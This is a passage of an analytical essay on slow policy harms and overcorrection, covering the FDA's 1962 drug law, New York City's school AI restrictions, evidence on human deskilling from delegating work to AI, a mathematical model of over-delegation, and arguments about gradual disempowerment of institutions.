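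That is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 yearly observations. The number of new compounds had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law, and Peltzman's result depends on his model's prediction that it would have recovered without the law. The FDA and others argued that researchers were running out of opportunities. Peltzman's partial answer was that a worldwide shortage should have affected Britain too. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 percent. His model implies a fall of about two-thirds for the same years. He thought the comparison with Britain understated the effect, because most British drugs came from firms that also sold in America and so had to consider the American law. The amendments probably caused much of the decline, though perhaps not all of it.

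Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from the absence of effective new drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. He treated the law's effects on safety in a separate work, so this estimate leaves out the benefit that the public had most wanted after thalidomide.

By the mid-1970s, critics complained of a *drug lag*, meaning that new medicines reached Americans late or not at all. According to a Cato Institute article, the FDA approved no drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain. Another Cato Institute article reports that developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. It also compares 17 innovative drugs a year after 1965 with 50 a year in 1955–60. That comparison is a little unfair,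 since the earlier period includes the 1959 peak but not the slump that followed.

A third Cato Institute article describes policymakers' reception of these evaluations as "exceedingly chilly". It also concedes that there is no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or rejects them too readily. Nobody knows a drug's risks and benefits precisely, and people disagree about how to weigh them.

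Approval did become faster in stages. New managers at the FDA's heart and kidney division cleared a backlog of blood pressure drugs after 1973. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (*History of Federal Regulation*) let the FDA charge companies fees to fund faster reviews. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after Congress renewed a similar fee system for generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. It also estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

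Congress took about a year to respond to thalidomide but thirty years to pass the user fee act. One reason may be that the harm from slow approval is much harder to see. People could see the children whom thalidomide had injured, but a patient who dies because no company developed the right drug looks like any other patient who dies of the disease. The overcorrection therefore caused its own slow harm, which took a long time to detect.

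Congress never restored the law as it stood in 1961, however. Companies still have to prove that a drug works, and later changes mostly sped up the FDA's review of that proof. The slow reviews of the 1960s and early 1970s seem to have been an overreaction, but it is doubtful that the law as a whole was.

### Whether incidents help with slow harms

The thalidomide scandal helped Kefauver deal with the slow, unexciting harm of patients wasting money on drugs that didn't work. He had been holding hearings on that harm since 1959 and had a remedy ready when the scandal broke. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* suggests that governments do most of their reorganising during the peak of public concern or shortly after it, so somebody who starts studying a slow harm on the day of an incident will probably be too late.

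Incidents can also draw attention away from slow harms. Downs expected new issues to replace old ones, and a legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time. A law written in response to an incident, and the office that enforces it, may cover only that kind of incident. Meyer suggests, based on six pilot cases, that governments are more likely to misjudge threats when they have learned the wrong lesson from an earlier incident, or when each department looks at only one kind of threat.

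If an AI system broke into a company's computers, for example, the incident would be a direct argument for stricter security rules, which would do nothing for workers who were gradually losing their skills. But a legislator with a draft ready could add a requirement for regular tests of those skills, much as Congress added proof of efficacy to a law that passed because of a safety scare. The institutions that survive the cycle are another reason for hope. Downs thought that a once-prominent problem would on average get more attention afterwards than one that had never been discovered. We don't know how often incidents help in this way, and thalidomide is a famous case partly because so much changed.

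### When a reversal is sensible

Alternating between policies may also be a reasonable response to changing evidence. A crash is a sign that the danger was larger than people thought, and a long calm that it was smaller. A government that never reversed itself would have to ignore some of this evidence.

Suppose the chance of a crash is either 2 or 5 percent a year, and regulators think the two equally likely. Their best estimate is then 3.5 percent. A crash in the next year should raise it to about 4.1 percent, while ten years without a crash should lower it to only about 3.3 percent. On these assumptions, a calm decade is a weak reason to relax the rules, and weaker still if the rules helped prevent a crash. A crash can justify a much larger change in the rules if it reveals a danger that nobody had considered.

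Another test is whether changes in officials' views are predictable. If officials already use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their view of a danger, because whatever made the revision predictable should already have affected that view. Coffee wrote that the weakening of Dodd-Frank's stress tests, which he thought might be the law's most useful provision, was predictable. If it was, memory and lobbying probably explain it better than new evidence does. The test works less well for changes to the rules themselves, because a government may sensibly plan to relax a rule once compliance has served its purpose.

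### AI in New York's schools

New York City has reversed its policy on AI in schools twice. It blocked ChatGPT in early 2023, lifted the block a few months later, and restricted AI again in September 2026 (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). The city's school district is the country's largest (ABC News, 2026, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*).

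New York City's new policy bars pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, from using generative AI at school for one year. It covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the total. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports exceptions for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* reports that high schools may run five pilot programmes for up to 50,000 students, some of which limit each student to 15 or 20 minutes a week. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city would spend the year studying the technology's effects. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that days before classes began, schools still lacked important details, including which tools the ban covered.

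The pause is a good precaution. The city is acting before anyone has long-run evidence, but it can easily reverse the decision, and the pause ends after a year unless someone renews it. The pause mainly disadvantages pupils who would have learned more with AI, and nobody knows how many there are.

The pause is less useful as a way to gather evidence. It covers all the younger pupils at once, so the city can't compare them with pupils of the same age who still use AI at school. The pilots involve older students, and 15 minutes a week may be too little to have a noticeable effect. Comparisons with other cities could help, though pupils everywhere can still use AI at home. A year is also short if the harm is a gradual loss of skill. When the pause ends, the city will probably have to decide what to do next without knowing the long-run effect, and the decision may depend on how worried the public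 is at the time.

It is hard to say whether the city has been overreacting, underreacting or learning. Chatbots improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, which alone could justify a new policy. But the city also had a new mayor, and Gould describes a national backlash against AI. Three decisions are too few to show a predictable pattern. The city would learn more from the pause if it regularly tested what pupils can do without AI and kept testing the same pupils for several years after the pause ended.

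## How long the loss of human skill takes to show after work goes to AI

New York could test its pupils without AI for several years and still miss a loss of skill that takes a decade to appear. Other losses may show within months. *Delegation* means handing a task to an AI system, and *unassisted skill* is how well a person or organisation performs that task without the system. Unassisted skill is a stock that grows through practice and teaching and shrinks through forgetting and retirement. Delegation can stop the practice in a day, but the stock takes longer to shrink, and people may take even longer to measure it.

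### Three kinds of loss

Delegating work to AI can reduce a profession's skill in three ways. *Deskilling* happens when people lose a skill because they no longer practise it. *Never-skilling* happens when beginners don't acquire the skill. A profession can also lose its future trainers if employers stop hiring the beginners who would have become experts and taught the next group.

An experienced translator at an agency who starts correcting machine drafts may lose her skill over months or years. A new colleague who has worked from machine drafts since his first day has much less skill to lose. The agency finds out what he can't do when he first has to translate a difficult contract alone, which could be five years later. If the agency hires no beginners, its translations may not get worse until the experienced staff retire.

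*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the failures it discusses, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. It also considers deskilling the simplest to treat in principle, by bringing back the lost practice. But the decline is visible only if somebody repeats the assessment without AI, and the translator may never sit another exam. Never-skilling is harder to spot because the beginner has no earlier score. The agency could compare him with beginners from ten years ago only if it had tested them and kept the results.

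### Better results from weaker people

Suppose a bookkeeper finds 80 of every 100 errors in a set of accounts, and an AI system finds 85. If they miss errors independently, they find 97 together, because only 3 get past both. Some years later the system finds 95, but the bookkeeper is out of practice and finds only 50. Together they now find 97.5.

The firm sees a slight improvement. It would discover the loss only if the system failed and the bookkeeper missed 50 errors in 100 instead of 20. A longer record can help reveal a faint trend in noisy data, but it won't reveal this loss if the AI is on for every measurement. The bookkeeper may not notice the loss either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's logical reasoning scores, but they overestimated how well they had done.

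The bookkeeper's loss of skill can be detected, as asbestosis could be in 1906. Anyone could test her by switching the system off for an afternoon and giving her some accounts, so if the firm never finds out, it is probably because nobody tested her.

### Minutes and hours

The fastest effects appear within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants practised on a series of problems, either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

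| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone with AI who was bad at fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a pretest without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily be due to chance.

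Even if the AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, so they must also have made more mistakes on the problems they tried.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are safe. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 percent, well above the 77 percent in the control group, although both had worked without help. The groups therefore probably differed in something besides their use of AI, even though their pretest scores were similar.

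*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. When help from a simulated AI assistant cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Here too, the people who asked for help may have found the puzzles harder to begin with.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a tool for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

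The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the total. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

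Again, the results seemed to depend largely on how people used the AI. Four programmers who only asked for code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who only asked about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two who generated the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 percent. These groups are far too small to establish which habits are best.

Shen and Tamkin also found that unassisted skill can be hard to measure. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite more explicit instructions. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens. An employer who sends staff an online test and trusts them to work without AI may well overestimate their unassisted skill.

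These experiments mostly measure missed practice. Liu and colleagues' participants lost about ten minutes of it, and no one knows whether they had caught up by the next day. The effect might also build up with daily use. Liu and colleagues suggest a reinforcing loop, in which quick answers make unaided work feel harder, so people delegate more, but they didn't test this.

### Weeks and months

Experiments with students cover somewhat longer periods. Liu and colleagues report that Bastani and colleagues (2025) found high school students did worse in mathematics on their own after practising with GPT-4. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Liu and colleagues also cite Barcaui (2025), who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. An OECD review fits this pattern. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*,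 the review found several studies in which people did better with generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access.

Students are still acquiring their skills, so these results are about never-skilling. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths during the examination, and used it on some patients but not others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

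*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews results in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations afterwards. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience, so they had skills that could decline.

But the comparison was not a randomised experiment, and something else may have changed over those six months. The study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The two groups of patients also differed, and adjusting for this may not have removed every difference that mattered. However, the later group included more men, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it.

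*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that other measures of detection didn't decline significantly, but this is weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than it seems. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by 20 percent, almost exactly as much in proportion as the main measure. This fall just missed the usual threshold for significance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

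*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

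| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

This is good news, but it doesn't refute the Polish finding. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Skill lost while using AI may return soon after people stop. AI also made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors. They may not have relied on it much, so they would have had little reason to lose their skills. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for about two years by the last phase, so ordinary learning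 could have hidden a loss.

The trial was also rather small for its purpose. By the usual formula, researchers need roughly 1,300 examinations in each phase to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change from a rate of 30 percent, and neither group of doctors did that many. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a longer period, analysing 4,712 patients at a Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, after the hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept up their high detection rate, and the others showed no significant change. The difference between these results and the Polish ones remains unexplained. Regular practice without AI does not clearly account for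 it, because the Polish doctors also did some of their examinations without AI. Deskilling within three months seems possible in colonoscopy but is far from established.

### Years

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, so they are the best available guide to what happens over years. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots were still good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

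Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues in which pilots' thinking skills had deteriorated significantly after only four months without flying. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot using an autopilot still sits in the cockpit and watches. The NASA team therefore thought that pilots might keep their thinking skills if they actively supervised the automation, according to Inside Science.

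*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, is less reassuring about flying by hand. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing and concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to automation, because long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and would get little landing practice anyway. The two studies may be compatible if pilots can still land safely but lose some precision.

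Neither study can show how many years the loss took, because that would require testing the same pilots repeatedly from the start of their careers.

Aviation may also be a poor guide to other professions. Pilots whose skills have faded once learned to fly without automation, but a programmer who started work in 2026 may never have worked without AI. AI systems may also take over the thinking in a job, while an autopilot does one part of a pilot's work. If thinking skills fade faster than manual flying skills, office work could be more vulnerable than flying.

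### A decade or more

The slowest loss starts with hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

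Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The original study tried to control for such shocks. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes such research as measuring the correlation between employment trends and exposure to AI, which does not show that AI caused the trends.

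The timing gives some support to both sides. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is a little early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT only appeared that November, while American interest rates began rising that spring. But the gap has widened steadily since August 2025, which is harder to explain by a shock from several years earlier. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

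The supply of experts depends less on why hiring fell than on whether it recovers. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 beginners a year, each of whom works for 40 years and can train others after ten. It has 30,000 experienced members. If hiring falls by 19 percent and stays there, the number of experienced members doesn't change for ten years. By year 20, the profession has 1,900 fewer, a drop of 6 percent.

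If employers noticed the shortage in year 20 and restored hiring at once, the shortage would still double to 13 percent by year 30, because new recruits would need ten years to become experienced. It would stay at that level until year 40, when members of the smaller age groups start to retire. This assumes that the young people who were not hired never join the profession later and that it will need as many experts as before, neither of which is certain. AI might also shorten or lengthen the ten years of training.

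People can detect the fall in hiring of beginners from payroll records within months, decades before its full effect on expertise. This gives them a kind of leading indicator that asbestos investigators lacked. But a profession with fewer beginners looks healthy, and it may even be more productive for a while, because experienced staff spend less time teaching.

Beginners who do find jobs may also learn less from their seniors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is an interview study of junior software developers. In 12 of its 13 interviews, developers had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write code because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and overall software design. Most thought learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but the developers' account is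 plausible.

### Skills that survive and skills that people can spare

AI doesn't always weaken learning. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that learners who received feedback on how they were using AI did about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had AI help. These findings are compatible with the harm that Bastani and colleagues found, because a system that makes students think is quite different from one that answers for them. Which result applies outside the experiments depends mostly on which kind of system people choose when they are tired and have a deadline.

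Some deskilling may also be worth accepting. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they didn't, a gain of 8 points. In Poland, the detection rate fell by 6 points among patients examined without AI. If both figures applied to the same hospital, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI for more than about 43 percent of its patients. If it used AI for everyone, the loss of skill would reduce detection only when the system failed.

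This comparison may overstate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in earlier trials may have done worse without AI because they had already become used to it. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without examining the design of each trial. Studies of AI in everyday practice have also found smaller benefits, or none.

People can also do without some skills. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let accountants stop doing raw calculations and spend their time on tax strategy, and few clients would want them to go back. A lost skill matters mainly if people still need it to take over when the system fails, to check the system's work, or to learn something else. Liu and colleagues give fractions as an example of the last case, because a calculator can handle them but students need to understand them before they can learn algebra. We can judge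 whether a lost skill matters more easily for accounting, in hindsight, than for programming now.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also weighs the evidence of deskilling against many contrary results from earlier technologies. This comparison is a reasonable starting point, but its value depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies.

### How long a proper test would take

Short experiments cannot measure decay over years. An effect that appears after 15 minutes might vanish overnight, level off or grow. The colonoscopy studies from Norway and Japan lasted about three years, but neither compared doctors who had AI with similar doctors who never did. None of the studies described here follows the same workers' unassisted skill for a decade. Generative AI hasn't been in wide use that long.

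Longer experiments are feasible. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year experiment in schools with the AI tutor Khanmigo, though a tutoring experiment is a better test of learning than of skill loss.

The time needed also depends on how many people take part. Detecting a five-point fall in results takes roughly 1,300 examinations before AI is introduced and 1,300 after. A doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year without AI would need more than four years for each set. Twenty such doctors pooling their results would need about 11 weeks for each set, but they would have to do the second set without AI, and some patients might reasonably object. A hospital with no results from before it introduced AI can't make the comparison at all.

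The table gives rough estimates. The detection times assume that somebody tests people without AI or keeps records of hiring.

| Skill | Time to loss | Time to detection | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions and reading comprehension | 10–15 minutes | Same day | Three randomised experiments, but nobody knows whether the effect lasts |
| Understanding a new code library | Under an hour | Same day with a quiz, otherwise perhaps at the first serious error | One small randomised experiment |
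| School mathematics | A period of practice with AI | The next exam without AI | Experimental, and the result depends on the type of AI |
| Finding adenomas | Three months, if it happens | Weeks for a large group of doctors, years for one | One study found a loss and two did not |
| Pilots' thinking skills | Four months without flying, unknown with automation | The next test without automation | Small studies that agree with each other |
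| Pilots' control by hand | Probably years | The next test of precise manual flying | Mixed |
| A profession's supply of experts | Ten years or more | Months from hiring records, over ten years from a shortage | Good data on hiring, disputed cause, no data yet on later skill |

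## Whether trial and error can correct over-delegation to AI

Measuring a loss of skill doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. A worker can compare her results with an AI system's every day, always favour whichever does better, and gradually lose the ability to do the work herself. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this process mathematically. The learner in the model gets immediate feedback and reads it correctly, so delay doesn't cause the loss of skill.

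### A learner who favours whichever does better

The learner faces many similar tasks. Her unassisted skill is θ, which runs from 0 to 1, and she delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI system with skill θa. Her error on a task she does herself is (1 − θ)², so someone with a skill of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 and someone with a skill of 0.8 has an error of 0.04. Two equations describe how her skill and her delegation change:

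dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) stands for learning through practice, which is faster when she does more of the tasks herself and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ stands for forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with her current skill, and Δ sets how strongly disuse reduces skill. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps her skill between 0 and 1 and slows the changes near either end.

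In the second equation, she delegates more when her error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller. The gain κ is how strongly she reacts to the difference. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

If she always delegated a fixed share p of her work, her skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ at 2 and a fifth of her work delegated, her skill settles at two-thirds, whatever level it started at. Delegating a fixed share therefore lowers skill somewhat but doesn't make it keep falling.

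Letting her adjust her delegation creates a reinforcing loop. Delegation lowers her skill, lower skill makes the AI look better by comparison, and she delegates more. The model then has two stable outcomes, one where she does everything herself with full skill and one where she delegates everything and has no skill left.

Between these outcomes is a *saddle*, a point where nothing changes until the system is disturbed, but almost any small push moves it away, as at the top of a mountain pass between two valleys. In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, θa is 0.5, Δ is 2 and κ is 3. Delegation stays constant only when the learner is exactly as good as the AI, so θ must be 0.5. Her skill stays constant only when practice balances forgetting, so (1 − p) × 0.5 = 2 × p × 0.5, which gives p = 1/3.

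A boundary runs through the saddle and separates the learners who will end up with full skill from those who will end up with none. Solving the equations numerically gives the largest share that a learner can delegate at the start and still end up with full skill:

| Learner's skill at the start | Limit when the AI's skill is 0.5 | Limit when the AI's skill is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.2% |
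| 0.4 | 24% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 11% |

Beginners have the least room, because they lose the comparison with the AI by the widest margin.

Suppose two trainees start with a skill of 0.4 and use the weaker AI. The cautious one delegates 20 percent of his work and the keen one 30 percent, so the first starts below the 24 percent limit and the second above it. The units of time are arbitrary.

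| Time | Cautious trainee delegates | His skill | Keen trainee delegates | Her skill | Average error in all her work | Most she could delegate and still recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 24% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 27% |
| 4 | 22% | 0.56 | 55% | 0.39 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 6 | 15% | 0.61 | 78% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 14% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.69 | 97% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 6% |
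| 10 | 3% | 0.76 | over 99% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2% |

The keen trainee's work never gets worse than it was on her first day. An employer who looked only at her output would see it improve, with a small setback in the middle. Even a test of her unassisted skill at time 2 would reassure the employer, because she would score higher than on her first day, although her skill had just begun to fall.

### Correcting the wrong error

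The keen trainee notices as soon as the AI does the work better than she does, and she is never wrong about this. She responds in the direction that reduces her error today. The equations also assume that she knows exactly how good she is. But she corrects only the error in her output. Her rule sets no target for her skill, so she treats a fall in her skill as another reason to delegate.

More responsive feedback (a higher κ) would make this worse for her. Huang and Vishnoi prove that it lowers the limit for people less skilled than the AI and raises it for people more skilled. Reacting quickly leads an expert to take work back sooner, but it leads a beginner to give up practice sooner.

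A better AI also enlarges the low-skill region, as the last column of the first table shows. For any imperfect starting skill and any amount of delegation, however small, a sufficiently skilled AI would put the learner in that region. The AI can also improve while people are learning. If the skill of the trainees' AI jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 at time 4, the cautious trainee would be delegating 22 percent, above his new limit of about 4 percent, and he too would end up with no skill.

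Better AI also makes delegation look good for longer. A learner who uses AI can outperform the person she would have been without it only until that person's skill would have matched the AI's. If she starts with a skill of 0.4, her advantage lasts at most 0.7 units of time when the AI's skill is 0.5, 5.1 units when it is 0.8 and 10.9 units when it is 0.9. The keen trainee loses her advantage after about a quarter of a unit, but she can't tell, because she can't see how good she would have become without AI.

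### What delay would add

Huang and Vishnoi tried versions of the model with noisy feedback, mistaken beliefs about the AI, several skills, and some learning from the AI's answers. All of them still produced the two outcomes, though learning from the AI raised the lower one above zero. None of the versions includes a delay.

The effect of a delay depends on who is slow. If the learner is slow to notice that the AI has overtaken her, she keeps practising until she does. Near the saddle point, a delay of two time units in her comparison slows the drift away from that point, in either direction, by about 30 percent. Being slow to appreciate a good AI system may therefore mildly protect a beginner.

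Delay does more harm to somebody who is trying to protect her skill. Suppose her employer tests her without AI, cuts her delegation once, and then leaves her free to choose again. He has to cut it from 30 percent to below 24 percent at the start, from 55 percent to below 23 percent at time 4, and from 97 percent to below 6 percent at time 8. Close to the saddle, the distance from it doubles about every 1.9 units of time, so the tolerable delay is short, as it is for other self-reinforcing harms.

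The correction also looks worse the longer the employer waits. At time 2, cutting his employee's delegation to 25 percent raises the average error in her work from 0.29 to 0.30, which he might not notice. At time 8, cutting it to 5 percent raises the error from 0.26 to about 0.66. An employer who judged the change by its results would probably reverse it within days. If she did everything herself, she would need about 1.6 units of time to regain the skill she started with, and her work would be worse than the AI's throughout that time.

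In the model, however, the loss never becomes irreversible, because a large enough cut will work as long as she has any skill left. Real recovery may also be quicker than in the model, where people regain a skill no faster than they first learned it. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that relearning usually takes less time. That should help an experienced translator who is out of practice, but not a new colleague who never learned to translate without a machine.

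### How much weight the model can bear

Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a description of possible patterns and have not fitted it to data on real people. Their only example of fitting it uses invented figures for four periods. The percentages in the tables are therefore illustrations rather than estimates, and a unit of time in the model could be a week or several years.

Two of the model's assumptions make the results more dramatic. The first is that learners care only about the quality of today's work, so nobody practises for a career, out of pride, or because a teacher insists. The second is that anyone who never uses AI eventually reaches a skill of 1, which is higher than any AI's skill in the model. The finding that AI users always do worse in the long run depends on the second assumption. If people working alone levelled off at 0.7 and the AI's skill was 0.9, delegating everything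 would produce better work for as long as the AI was available.

The evidence on skill loss doesn't yet test the model. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found growths about as often after they stopped using AI as before they had it, so their skill didn't appear to be sliding towards zero. But the trial decided when they had AI, so their own comparisons couldn't start the loop. A proper test would follow people who choose how much to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against the model if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled, or if better AI didn't lower the limit. Researchers would also have to give participants randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, because people who pick which tasks to do themselves may pick the ones they are good at.

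The model is most useful for showing that correction can fail even with perfect information and no delay, so it is a stronger argument against relying on output than for any particular forecast.

### From one learner to a society

An employer can still correct a trainee's mistake, and a government can correct an employer's. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken their ability to do so too. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. For over a century, around 60 percent of American GDP has gone to paying for labour, and governments depend on citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

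Taxes are the clearest example. A government that depends on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. That reason weakens if the government lives mostly on taxes from AI companies, much as some oil states depend little on their citizens. Armies are another example, because rulers have to be careful when soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force might remove that check.

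The correcting loop weakens as the harm grows, because people's ability to respond depends on the role they are losing. One institution may also be unable to make up for another's failure. If people lose their wages to AI, a government can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

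This mechanism is plausible, but its strength is uncertain. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so institutions formed while a government needs its people can outlast that need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. These cases suggest that deliberate influence, such as voting, can do much to keep governments responsive even when they depend less on people's work. The comparisons are imperfect because pensioners live among millions of workers, Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, and no society has tested what happens when hardly anyone is needed.

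*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a more specific chain of causes. AI systems that compete for attention push officials towards visible crises. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more decisions. The staff who could have questioned those decisions leave or lose their expertise, which makes further delegation look sensible. The paper puts part of this into an equation:

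next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δD − α)

Capacity is the ability to contest the AI's decisions, D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate, and α applies only while the capacity goes unused. The paper sets δ at 8 percent and α at 9 percent a year, so an institution that delegated everything would lose half its capacity in under four years. With these rates, the paper estimates that the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away. With other rates, the estimate ranges from 8 to 50 years.

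The forecast deserves little weight. Its equation lets capacity fall or stay level but never rise, so the paper assumes permanent loss rather than showing it. The paper supports its rate of skill loss partly with a study, even though that study is entitled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Its test against the American budget treats $150 billion as about 86 percent of federal spending in 2007, when actual spending was about $2.7 trillion. The underlying idea, that an office will forget how to make decisions if it never makes any, is much more believable than the numbers.

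### Comparing the clocks

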